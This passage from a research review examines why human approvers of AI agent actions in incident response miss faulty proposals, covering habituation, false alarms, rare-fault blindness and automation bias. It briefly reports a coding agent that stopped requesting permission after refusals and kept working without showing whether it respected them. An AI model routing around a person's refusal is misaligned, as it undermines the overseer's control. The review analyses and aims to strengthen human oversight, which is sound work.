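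Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, so users who follow this advice do their most dangerous work in manual mode. Manual mode would then have more production-level harm even if their reviews were excellent. This comparison therefore adds little to the experiment, in which people and the classifier at least judged the same commands.

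### What practitioners say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher, since the answers are self-reported.

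About 77% of respondents also said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Some interviewees don't let agents use production and cloud systems at all. If people behave as they describe, a restart of a live service should get more scrutiny than a routine command on a laptop.

Some 70% of the respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, which is doubtful given the 13.6% catch rate, even allowing for the two figures coming from different groups. Yan found a similar gap between people's impressions and their results. He compared people who were asked to approve each action with a group that had an automated reviewer and a group that wrote their own standing rules. All three groups reported a high degree of control, although those with their own rules blocked markedly fewer out-of-scope actions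 than those who were asked to approve each one. Engineers' belief that they review carefully therefore isn't much evidence that their approval step stops bad actions.

Time pressure came up repeatedly in the interviews. One person described having three hours to deliver something and said, "I'm not going to read anything." Another said there were too many requests to go through. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn that a run of approvals may come from fatigue or a deadline rather than a stable preference.

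Yan's figures support this warning. Before the simulated day began, he asked participants which actions an assistant should never take. People in the group that wrote its own rules later approved 24 of 56 requests for actions they themselves had put in the "never" category. The warning applies directly to Microsoft's advice to switch a trigger to Autonomous once a team notices it always approves the proposals.

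One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking but continued the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new method respected the refusals. During an incident, an engineer who denies a restart because the diagnosis looks wrong may mean to reject any fix based on that diagnosis, while the agent looks for another way to act on it. Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to let people specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach.

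### From coding agents to incidents

*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) is the nearest study of real on-call work. Eight Amazon engineers, who took weekly turns on call for a data-reporting service, handled 232 incidents with an agent over 17 weeks. The agent consulted the team's runbook (its written instructions for known problems), searched the logs, and typically posted an assessment within 36 seconds. The engineers carried out the repairs. D'Antonio and Xie tracked how long incidents stayed open and how often the team updated the runbook, but not how often the agent's assessment was wrong or whether the engineers noticed.

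*Log-Insight* (2026), a paper about a tool that diagnoses incidents from log data, gives a more reassuring account. When the tool was new, engineers were reluctant to act on its summaries during serious outages and first checked individual pieces of evidence against the log database, which took less than 30 seconds each. This account comes from the people who built the tool and doesn't count the errors engineers caught. It also describes early use, and a third of the practitioners in Salerno's survey said they had become less careful over time.

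*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025) leaves testing with reliability engineers to future work, in which 10 to 15 of them would rate the system's output without knowing which version produced it. That study would show whether experts think the advice is good when they sit down to judge it, but not whether they would reject bad advice during an incident in the middle of the night.

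Any estimate for incidents therefore has to start from the coding evidence and adjust it. Engineers get fewer requests during incidents and will rarely answer 50 in one sitting, so the 17% from early in Anthropic's sessions is a better starting point than the 5%. On-call engineers also know the service and have to deal with the consequences if a fix goes wrong, which should make them more careful than a paid tester in someone else's environment.

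Engineers handling an incident have harder faults to catch than Anthropic's testers did. Anthropic planted clearly dangerous commands, which a tester could catch just by reading the prompt. A restart based on a wrong diagnosis is more like the harmless-looking report.csv, which an approver can catch only by knowing something the request leaves out. A tester also loses little by rejecting a command, because the agent just tries something else, whereas an engineer who rejects a fix lets the outage continue for now.

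It isn't possible to say which of these differences is larger. The team in the earlier example, with 10 faulty proposals among its 200 each month, would stop one or two of them at the testers' catch rate. It would stop four or five at the 45% that Hossain and colleagues measured with a conventional prompt, and six at Yan's 60%. Even at 60%, the team would approve four harmful or useless actions a month, and the agent would carry them out.

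Anthropic's advice to review production changes personally relies on reviewers being more attentive than its own testers were. In its earlier post, the company called the classifier a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks altogether, but wrote that for anyone "manually approving every action carefully, it's arguably a regression". On-call teams hope to have reviewers like these careful users, but Anthropic hasn't published how often such users catch bad actions.

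## Why do people stop reading repeated approval requests?

Escalation fatigue has at least three causes. Engineers may stop noticing a request they have seen many times, which is called habituation. They may have learned to pay less attention to a sender that usually raises false alarms. Or they may simply have too much work. The evidence for all three comes mostly from security warnings and hospital alerts, not from on-call engineers. Agent proposals also differ from warnings because quickly approving a sound proposal ends the incident, which rewards the engineer for not reading it.

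### Telling the causes apart

An engineer might approve a ninth restart of prod-api without opening the evidence because of habituation or workload. If the cause is habituation, a week off the rota or a request that looks different should bring back some of their attention. If it is workload, they would read the same request properly on a quiet afternoon. An engineer who had learned to distrust the agent would instead leave the request unanswered, and only a run of good proposals would change that.

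| Cause | What makes it worse | What should bring attention back | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Many requests that look alike, sound or not | A break, or a change in appearance | Fewer repeats, and a different look for serious requests |
| Learned distrust | A high share of false alarms | A run of alarms that turn out to be real | Removing the false alarms |
| Workload | Several requests at once, or other urgent work | A quieter shift | Limits on requests, or more people |

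Hospital software can be used to test these explanations because it records each alert and the clinician's response. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared overload with desensitisation, its term for habituation, in the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Acceptance of reminders fell by about 30% for each additional reminder in the same visit, and by about 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The amount of work a clinician had made no difference. Responses to newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time, although desensitisation predicts that they would.

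These clinicians seem to have been put off by getting several prompts at once and by prompts that contained no new information. An agent that asks for the same restart every night also gives its reviewers no new information. But the study only observed what clinicians did, and some may have had good reason to ignore a reminder. For example, it may have repeated because the patient had already refused the test.

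### What repetition does to attention

Laboratory studies find a much faster decline. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used fMRI to measure people's brain activity as they viewed security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. In another fMRI study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found the same effect with images of ordinary software, though it was stronger for security warnings. They concluded that people tune out warnings because of how the brain works, not because they are lazy or careless.

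In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured how attention to repeated warnings changed over a working week. Fifteen people lay in a brain scanner once a day for five days and looked at 260 images each time, including 40 security warnings that appeared four times each. An eye tracker counted how often their gaze paused on an image. The average fell from about 9 pauses on the first day to about 7 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight, and by the fifth day the scans no longer showed a significant recovery.

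Vance and colleagues also ran a field test, because fewer glances don't necessarily mean worse decisions. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps on their own phones, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a notice listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting photos or charging a credit card, and made them pass a quiz on those four first.

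When the notices always looked the same, the share of forbidden apps that students refused fell from 87% to 55%. These students saw fewer than five notices a day, while the team in the earlier example, with 200 proposals a month, gets six or seven a day. More than a third of the notices contained a forbidden permission, so rarity doesn't explain why the students stopped looking.

Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Students who installed a forbidden app suffered no harm, so some may have concluded that the rule didn't matter. Refusing an app also meant finding another one to rank. But in a second group, whose notices appeared with different colours, symbols or animations each time, refusals fell only from 87% to 76%. Changing the look of a notice wouldn't have swayed students who had decided that the forbidden apps were harmless, so much of the 32-point fall in the group whose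 notices stayed the same was probably habituation.

Time away also seemed to help. The odds that a student refused a forbidden app roughly doubled when the notice came after a break of at least a day, although the result was barely significant, and only on a one-sided test. An on-call rota gives engineers such breaks between turns. The engineer most at risk would be one in the middle of a busy week, approving similar requests every night.

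### Familiar-looking requests and unfamiliar dangers

Habituation can also spread to a request that a person has never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019), 600 people sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons until a browser security warning appeared that seemed to come from the website they were looking at. Half saw the warning right after the first picture. The other half had to dismiss a routine notice about their score after each picture, and saw the warning after 14 of these notices.

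One of the warnings, a request for the user's location, looked very much like the score notice. About 25% of people clicked through it when it came first, and about 46% when it came after the 14 notices (percentages calculated from the odds the paper reports). Click-through also rose for a second similar-looking warning, but it didn't rise significantly for two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and one about opening a spreadsheet containing macros.

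To rule out general tiredness, Vance and colleagues showed some people a picture of a yellow duck in place of a warning. People responded to the duck about as quickly after 14 notices as they had at the start. They had tired only of things that looked like the score notice, not of the task in general.

Azure SRE Agent uses the same Approve and Deny buttons for restarting a web app and for giving someone access rights, so an engineer who has approved thirty restarts may give their first access request just as little attention. An access request should probably look nothing like a restart, even though companies normally want their software to look consistent. However, the Batman experiment lasted about five minutes and participants had ten seconds per picture, so the effect may be weaker when requests are hours apart.

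### False alarms

People also stop responding to alarms because they've learned that the alarms are usually wrong, which researchers often call the cry-wolf effect. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) covers 48 studies that looked at alerts. Thirty found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alarms, including some that could have signalled that a patient was getting worse. In some hospitals, staff switched alarms off because earlier experience with them had been exhausting.

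In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, some clinicians described less fatigue from alerts they had found useless, because they no longer relied on them. A survey asking engineers whether they feel fatigued could therefore miss those who have given up on approval requests.

Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) provides evidence on a much larger scale, from more than 25 million browser warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious and phishing sites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked through 33% of Firefox's warnings that a site's encrypted connection couldn't be verified, and 70% of Chrome's. Connection warnings often appear because a harmless site is badly configured, so the cry-wolf effect may explain why people ignored them more often. It doesn't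 explain why Chrome's users ignored them at twice the rate of Firefox's, which may reflect differences in the warnings' design and in the browsers' users.

People don't ignore every warning. In these figures, most users turned back when a browser warned them that a site was malicious, even though browsers often show warnings.

### Limits on paging

Google's limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift mainly addresses workload. If every proposal counted as a page, the team with 200 proposals a month would exceed that limit, with more than three per shift.

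Limiting the number of pages per shift does little about repetition, since every page could be for the same restart. In its monitoring guidance, Google also recommends that every page require intelligence, and that a problem needing only a robotic response not trigger a page. Many teams buy an agent to take over this routine work. If the agent then wakes an engineer to approve each routine restart, the engineer is still getting pages that need only a robotic response.

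Nurses seem to pay less attention when they get more alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a review, describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who got fewer than 10. But a nurse with 20 alerts has more work, sees more repeats and probably gets more false alarms, so the comparison doesn't show which of the three a hospital should fix. The review treats alert fatigue as one problem, so its proposed remedies are mixed. They include ranking alerts by severity, asking clinicians to justify overriding the serious ones, and using software to suppress alerts that a particular clinician tends to ignore. Suppressing agents' proposals this way would be risky, because the requests that an engineer approves without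 reading would be the first to disappear.

### Why approving trains approval

People who learn to ignore false alarms save themselves unnecessary work. When proposed fixes keep working, people learn to approve them. An engineer presses Approve, memory use falls to 42%, the incident closes and the engineer goes back to bed. After enough nights like this, pressing the button can become an interface habit, which *Quantifying the Impact of Making and Breaking Interface Habits*, by Garaialde, Bowers and colleagues, describes as a fast, automatic response to a stable cue on the screen.

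The usual fix for the cry-wolf effect is to remove false alarms, which gives engineers good reason to take the remaining alarms more seriously. This may not work for approval requests, because engineers have good reason to check an agent's proposals less once the vendor has removed most of the faulty ones.

Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, ran an experiment with rewards that resemble an engineer's. They asked 1,236 online workers to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed "Unknown". In two of the three groups, each correct yes earned 2.5 or 10 cents, up to a total of 50 cents, and accepting one message from "Unknown" wiped out the whole bonus. Refusing never cost anything. (The researchers paid everyone the full amount in the end.)

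Before the test began, participants answered 1, 3 or 20 dialogs that all called for a yes. With ordinary dialogs, people who had answered 20 made wrong choices about 16 percentage points more often than those who had answered one. Bad messages were also rarer for the group with 20, so practice at saying yes may not be the only reason. The threat of losing a bonus reduced wrong choices by 12 to 14 points. Most people who lost their bonus did so on the first bad message.

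Engineers are seldom penalized so promptly for their mistakes. If a restart destroys the evidence of a memory leak, the engineer may hear about it days later or never. A team could copy the experiment's quick feedback by telling approvers promptly when a proposal they approved turned out to be faulty. The benefit may be small, because losing a larger bonus in the experiment was only weakly related to better choices afterwards. Fining engineers would be worse, since they could protect themselves by refusing everything. Refusing carried no penalty for participants, but during an outage it can keep customers waiting.

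### Delays, swipes and typed confirmations

Software designers have tried to break the habit by making it harder to press Yes. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested several pop-up designs. To habituate participants, they had them answer the same pop-up repeatedly for two and a half minutes. Then a line of text that had only shown the number of pop-ups changed to an instruction to press No and finish early. With an ordinary pop-up, 14% of people followed the instruction the first time it appeared. Highlighting the line in yellow on black barely helped. When people had to wait, drag the mouse across the line or retype it before they could press Yes, between 44% and 74% followed the instruction, and retyping worked best.

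*Harder to Ignore?*, a 2014 follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, varied the number of repeats. They reported that, unlike the other techniques, two that made people interact with the text didn't lose their effect as repeats increased. One was the swipe, in which the user drags the mouse across the line. Busse and colleagues repeated this test for the swipe and the ordinary pop-up, and got a less encouraging result.

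| Share who pressed No at the first opportunity | After 1 pop-up | After 20 pop-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, ordinary pop-up | 47% | 21% |
| Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, swipe | 58% | 55% |
| Busse and colleagues, ordinary pop-up | 28% | 15% |
| Busse and colleagues, swipe | 55% | 37% |

In the repeat experiment, the swipe still beat the ordinary pop-up by more than two to one, but it lost about a third of its effect over 20 pop-ups. In the experiment with the bonus, it cancelled out almost all the harm from repeating the pop-up 20 times. The swipe seems to help, but people may still get used to it.

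The swipe takes little time once people know it, though typing takes longer. The median swipe took 37 seconds the first time and under five with practice. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues estimated the lasting delay at three to four seconds, which would add up to less than 15 minutes a month across 200 proposals.

A less obvious drawback of a forced delay is that it also makes people refuse harmless requests. In another of the 2013 experiments, people had to decide whether to give an online game extra permissions. With an ordinary dialog, 51% granted a dangerous permission and 57% a harmless one. When the dialog made them wait ten seconds, 19% granted the dangerous permission and 24% the harmless one. The delay reduced approvals of both but did little to help people tell them apart. During an outage, a similar delay would stop good fixes about as often as bad ones.

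Requiring people to retype the publisher's name was more selective. When Bravo-Lillo and colleagues offered people software from "Miicr0s0ft", 61% installed it with an ordinary dialog and 32% did when they had to retype the name first. The rate for the version labelled with Microsoft's real name hardly changed, from 63% to 60%. But of the 31 people who retyped the fake name and still installed the software, 23 could later pick that name out of a list, so they had read the warning sign. In pilot tests, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. An engineer might similarly feel safe approving a restart if the agent checks its own work afterwards.

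Typing "prod-api" before a restart could catch a proposal that names the wrong service. It wouldn't catch a wrong diagnosis, such as one that overlooks a slow neighbouring service, because the engineer types only the name of the service being restarted. Requiring this often could also backfire. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users had already written rules to avoid some of its simple prompts, and an engineer who has to retype a service name several times a night has more reason to look for a workaround.

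Nearly all of this evidence comes from sessions lasting a few minutes. The three-week app experiment is the best guide to how long a remedy lasts. It had to introduce four new designs every four days, and refusals still fell by 11 points. If a team redesigns its approval message only once, the improvement will probably fade sooner.

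## Why are rare mistakes missed when the agent is usually right?

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Approvers are looking for faulty proposals, and these become rarer as the agent improves. Part of the effect is reasonable, since an approver who knows that 19 in 20 proposals are sound should want good evidence before rejecting one. A better agent normally still puts fewer bad fixes into production, but its approver stops a smaller share of the bad fixes it proposes.

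### One tool in a hundred pictures

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) simulated airport baggage screening. People looked at overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects on a grainy background and reported whether any of the objects was a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

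Detection gets even worse when targets appear less than 1% of the time. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyzed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So detection depends on how rare each kind of target is, as well as how rare targets are overall. Even if 5% of all its proposals were faulty, the team with 200 proposals a month would see a kind of fault with a 0.15% rate only about once every three months.

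Training doesn't stop people from missing rare targets. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that newly qualified screeners missed them too.

### Needing more evidence, or looking for less time

Signal detection theory helps separate the possible causes. Suppose every proposal arouses some suspicion in the approver. Faulty proposals arouse more on average, but the levels overlap, because a sound restart sometimes comes with an odd-looking graph and a faulty one with convincing evidence. Sensitivity (d′) is the difference between the average suspicion aroused by faulty and by sound proposals, in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the approver rejects a proposal.

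Rejecting a faulty proposal is a hit, and rejecting a sound one is a false alarm. An approver who raises the criterion for rejection makes fewer false alarms but misses more faults, and lowering it does the reverse. Only higher sensitivity, meaning a better ability to tell faulty proposals from sound ones, can reduce both errors at once.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets become rare, people require much stronger evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion), while their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) hardly changes. The true shift in criterion may be smaller than the pooled estimate, because the smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when small studies that find little effect go unpublished.

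People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that prevalence affects both how much evidence people need before they call an item a target and how long they search before they answer that there is none. An approver who needs more evidence might notice that a neighbouring service is slow and decide it's probably nothing, while one who stops early might never open that service's graph. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention instead, so the cause isn't settled.

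### An ideal approver who misses two thirds of the faults

Even an approver whose mind never wandered would miss many rare faults. Imagine one who uses all the evidence perfectly, knows what share of proposals are faulty, and wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible, counting a wrong approval and a wrong rejection as equally bad. Give this approver a sensitivity of 2 and let suspicion follow a bell curve for each kind of proposal. If we measure suspicion from the average sound proposal, the best criterion is

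d′/2 + ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a wrong rejection / cost of a wrong approval)] / d′

where p is the share of proposals that are faulty and ln is the natural logarithm.

When half the proposals are faulty and the costs are equal, the logarithm is zero and the criterion is 1, midway between the two averages. The approver misses about 16% of the faulty proposals. When 5% are faulty, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of a sound proposal, and the criterion rises to 2.47. Faulty proposals average a suspicion of 2, which is now below the criterion, so the approver misses 68% of them. When 1% are faulty, the approver misses 90% of them.

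If missing a faulty fix and rejecting a sound one are equally bad, this approver does best by approving nearly 98% of proposals. With 10 faulty proposals among 200, a criterion of 1 would catch eight of them instead of three, but it would also reject about 30 sound fixes instead of one. So the high approval rate here isn't a sign of laziness.

The two mistakes are seldom equally bad, though. Suppose a wrong approval does 20 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, because a bad restart throws away customers' orders while refusing a good one means a few more minutes of slow service. If 5% of proposals are faulty, the same approver should lower the criterion to 0.97, and would then miss only about 15% of the faulty proposals but reject about 16.5% of the sound ones, or 31 a month. An approver who couldn't read the proposals at all would do slightly better to reject them all than to approve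 them all, since a 5% chance of a loss of 20 outweighs a 95% chance of a loss of 1.

### What the approver stands to lose

The ratio of 20 to 1 may be right for the company but wrong for the engineer. At 3:51 a.m., an engineer who refuses a sound restart has to spend the next hour working on the problem by hand. If they approve a faulty one, the damage may not surface for days, and it was the agent that proposed it. An engineer who finds these outcomes equally unpleasant will approve almost everything. That is a sensible response to their situation, and telling them to pay attention doesn't change the consequences they face.

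Checking also takes time, and each hour of it finds fewer faults as the agent improves. If a ten-minute check caught every fault, an engineer would spend on average 3 hours 20 minutes per fault found when 5% of proposals are faulty, and nearly 17 hours when 1% are. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two Wharton professors, who call this effect the human-AI contracting paradox. A company may even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

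*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a reviewer who chooses how much effort to spend and is paid according to whether the final answers are correct. Effort only makes a difference when the AI is wrong, so the reward for it shrinks along with the error rate. Under simple schemes, such as a fixed sum per correct answer, the minimum payment that sustains a given effort is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate. It would be five times as high when 1% of the AI's answers are wrong as when 5% are. Under any scheme based only on accuracy, however elaborate, the payment has to grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

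Yin and colleagues assume that reviewers care only about pay and effort. On-call engineers usually also care about their service, and they have to face their colleagues when an incident goes badly. Laboratory work suggests that such motives matter. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that reward diminishes the low-prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports, according to its title, that intrinsic motivation does too. But a reminder to be careful provides neither reward nor motivation, and it doesn't change the 17-hour calculation.

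### Does a better agent let through fewer bad fixes?

The number of faulty proposals approved is the number of proposals, times the share that are faulty, times the share of faulty ones that the approver misses. Improving the agent makes faulty proposals rarer, but the approver then misses a larger share of them. The table applies this to 200 proposals a month, reviewed by the ideal approver with a sensitivity of 2 who treats wrong approvals and wrong rejections as equally bad.

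| Share of proposals faulty | Faulty proposals | Share missed | Let through | Stopped | Requests answered per faulty proposal stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 16% | 16 | 84 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 40 | 38% | 15 | 25 | 8 |
| 5% | 10 | 68% | 6.8 | 3.2 | 63 |
| 1% | 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 0.2 | about 1,000 |

When an agent goes from 100 faulty proposals to 40, almost as many get approved as before. The number approved even rises slightly at first, peaking at about 17 when 35% of proposals are faulty. Below that rate, it falls with every improvement. Any agent worth keeping is already below 35%, so in practice a better agent does mean fewer bad fixes in production. By the last row, though, the approver contributes very little, stopping one faulty proposal every five months while being interrupted a thousand times.

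The turning point depends on how heavily the approver weighs wrong approvals against wrong refusals. For an approver who weighs wrong approvals 20 times as heavily, it comes when about 10% of proposals are faulty. Cutting faulty proposals from 20 a month to 10 barely changes how many this approver lets through (1.6 before, 1.5 after). The team benefits mainly because the approver refuses fewer sound fixes, about 31 instead of 49.

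Better agents also tend to get more work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. That calculation leaves out the low-prevalence effect. If our team's agent went from 200 proposals a month with 5% faulty to 600 with 2.5% faulty, the share of faulty proposals that the ideal approver misses would rise from 68% to 80%. About 12 faulty proposals a month would then get through instead of 6.8, an increase of three quarters. With the fault rate halved, the team could take on roughly 70% more proposals before more faulty ones got through than at the start.

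All of this assumes that the remaining faults are as easy to spot as the old ones, which is doubtful because vendors probably fix the obvious mistakes first. If the new version eliminates only the three mistakes a month that the approver used to catch, just as many bad fixes will reach production, and the only faults left will be the ones the approver was already missing.

### Engineers aren't looking for tools in pictures

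Someone might reasonably object that this has little to do with an on-call engineer. Seeing a tool in a photograph only requires looking at the right spot, whereas an engineer reads an argument and can query the logs if it seems weak. Querying the logs raises the engineer's sensitivity in a way that staring at a picture doesn't.

Some evidence comes from tasks closer to judgement. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people do simulated clerical work with 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails. They were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell faster as attacks became rarer. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because the filter that removes most attacks makes people worse at catching the rest. At 1%, each person saw only about three attacks, so the exact rates are uncertain.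 *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, another phishing experiment, used equal numbers of phishing and genuine emails because realistic rates would have required each participant to judge far more emails.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students looked at one white blood cell at a time and decided whether it was cancerous, so the task required no searching. When they knew that 10% of the cells were cancerous, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones.

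The best counter-evidence comes from *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), in which 51 people saw coloured dots one at a time and judged whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the share of blue ones dropped from 50% to 10% without warning. When people got feedback after each answer on whether they were right, they became more reluctant to call a dot blue, which is the usual effect. Without feedback, the same people became more willing to call a dot blue, including dots they had earlier called purple. In more realistic tasks that Caruso and colleagues review, such as spotting road hazards, withholding feedback removed the effect but didn't reverse it.

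An approver who got no feedback might therefore grow stricter as faults became rare. Engineers do get feedback, though, and most of it encourages approving. If they wrongly refuse a restart, they find out quickly, because the outage continues until somebody restarts the service. But Epping's students missed half the cancerous cells without any feedback during the main test, so knowing that faults are rare may be enough to make people miss them.

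The available measurements suggest that a sensitivity of 2 is generous. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's judgements of teaching videos and had experts check them. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct judgements, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.1. The same calculation gives about 1.3 for the volunteers who saw Hossain's conventional prompt and 1.8 for Yan's participants who were asked to approve each action. These figures are rough because each pools people with different habits. At a sensitivity of 1.1, if 5% of fixes were faulty and wrong approvals and wrong refusals were equally harmful, even an ideal approver would catch only about 2% of the faults. If wrong approvals were 20 times as harmful, the ideal approver would catch a little over 70% of the faults and refuse about 30% of the sound fixes.

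The chance to investigate helps only if people use it well. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes silently defective. Those who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and others saw the evidence but misread it. Lowering the criterion wouldn't have helped them much, because they weren't suspicious to begin with.

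The size of the effect in photographs can't be carried over to incidents. But engineers probably also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, since the effect appears with emails and single cells too. A direct test would give groups of engineers a long run of proposals, with a different share of faulty ones for each group, and let them query the logs as they normally would.

### What has reduced the effect

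Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss rare targets more often than common ones, have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that making people wait before answering didn't eliminate the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Filming people improved their detection overall but didn't change the gap between rare and common targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations from 2007, only one of which helped people find more rare targets. It used short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, but it also produced more false alarms. Becker and colleagues had success by scattering known targets through the task, though mostly for targets that resembled the planted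 ones.

Becker and colleagues describe an experiment that asked people which item most resembled the target, rather than whether a target was there. The tendency to miss rare targets disappeared, but people now chose an item in every picture. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target, the tendency returned. An approval form that asks the engineer to name the weakest part of a proposal might have the same problem, because the engineer must still approve or deny it.

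The studies of paired searchers that Becker and colleagues cite disagree on whether adding a second person helps, so the benefit of a second approver is uncertain. It depends heavily on how the two decisions are combined. Epping and colleagues found that a majority vote of seven students did worse on rare cancerous cells than the average student, because the average student was wrong about those cells more than half the time. But if either of two approvers can reject a fix, and each independently misses 68% of faults, both will miss only 46%. Their misses won't be fully independent if both rely on the same three lines of evidence from the agent.

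In a field experiment from Epping's work, 290 users of a medical labelling app judged cells, 20% of which were cancerous. The combined yes-or-no votes of nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. When people instead gave probabilities, which the researchers corrected using cells whose correct labels they already knew, the combined judgement missed about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

No team has nine approvers awake in the middle of the night, and the correction needs a set of past judgements with known outcomes. One approver could still record how likely a proposal is to be faulty, and the team could decide in advance the probability above which it would reject a proposal. If a wrong approval does 20 times as much harm as a wrong rejection, that threshold is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. The engineer would then be responsible for judging the evidence, and the company for setting the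 threshold and accepting the resulting delays.

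## Why do engineers accept a wrong diagnosis that the evidence contradicts?

Suppose someone changed a setting at 1:25 a.m. so that prod-api keeps more data in memory. The agent checks the deployment history and finds nothing, because the history lists software releases but not changes to settings. All three lines of evidence in its 3:47 message are still true, including that memory has been climbing since 1:30. But the restarted service will load the same setting, and if memory climbs at the same pace, the alert will return soon after six.

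A slow leak usually builds from the moment a service starts, so the 1:30 start of the climb in the message suggests that something happened at about that time. An engineer who went looking would probably find the change within minutes. If the engineer instead finds the message convincing and presses Approve, that is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without seeking or weighing contrary evidence.

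### Commission, omission and some lookalikes

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Acting on a wrong recommendation is a commission error, and missing a problem because the automation didn't flag it is an omission error. The prod-api engineer makes both, by approving a restart that will help only temporarily and by overlooking a changed setting that the agent never mentioned. Refusing the restart would avoid only the commission error, because somebody would still have to find the setting.

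An engineer with automation bias has read the message and could explain it to a colleague, whereas one who approves out of habituation has barely read it. A more eye-catching message therefore wouldn't help much against automation bias.

Trusting an agent that is usually right becomes a bias only when contrary evidence is available and the approver doesn't look at it or gives it too little weight.

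Engineers can also get attached to their own first idea. Someone who guesses "memory leak" before looking at the evidence, and then notices only what fits, would make the same mistake without an agent. But an agent that answers first can supply that idea. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this as anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before forming their own. An experimenter can separate the two causes by asking for a diagnosis before showing the agent's, because anyone who then switches from a right answer to a wrong one is following the agent.

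### Following the aid against the instruments

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced events and told them how to respond. The instructions warned that the monitor could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the monitor missed six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

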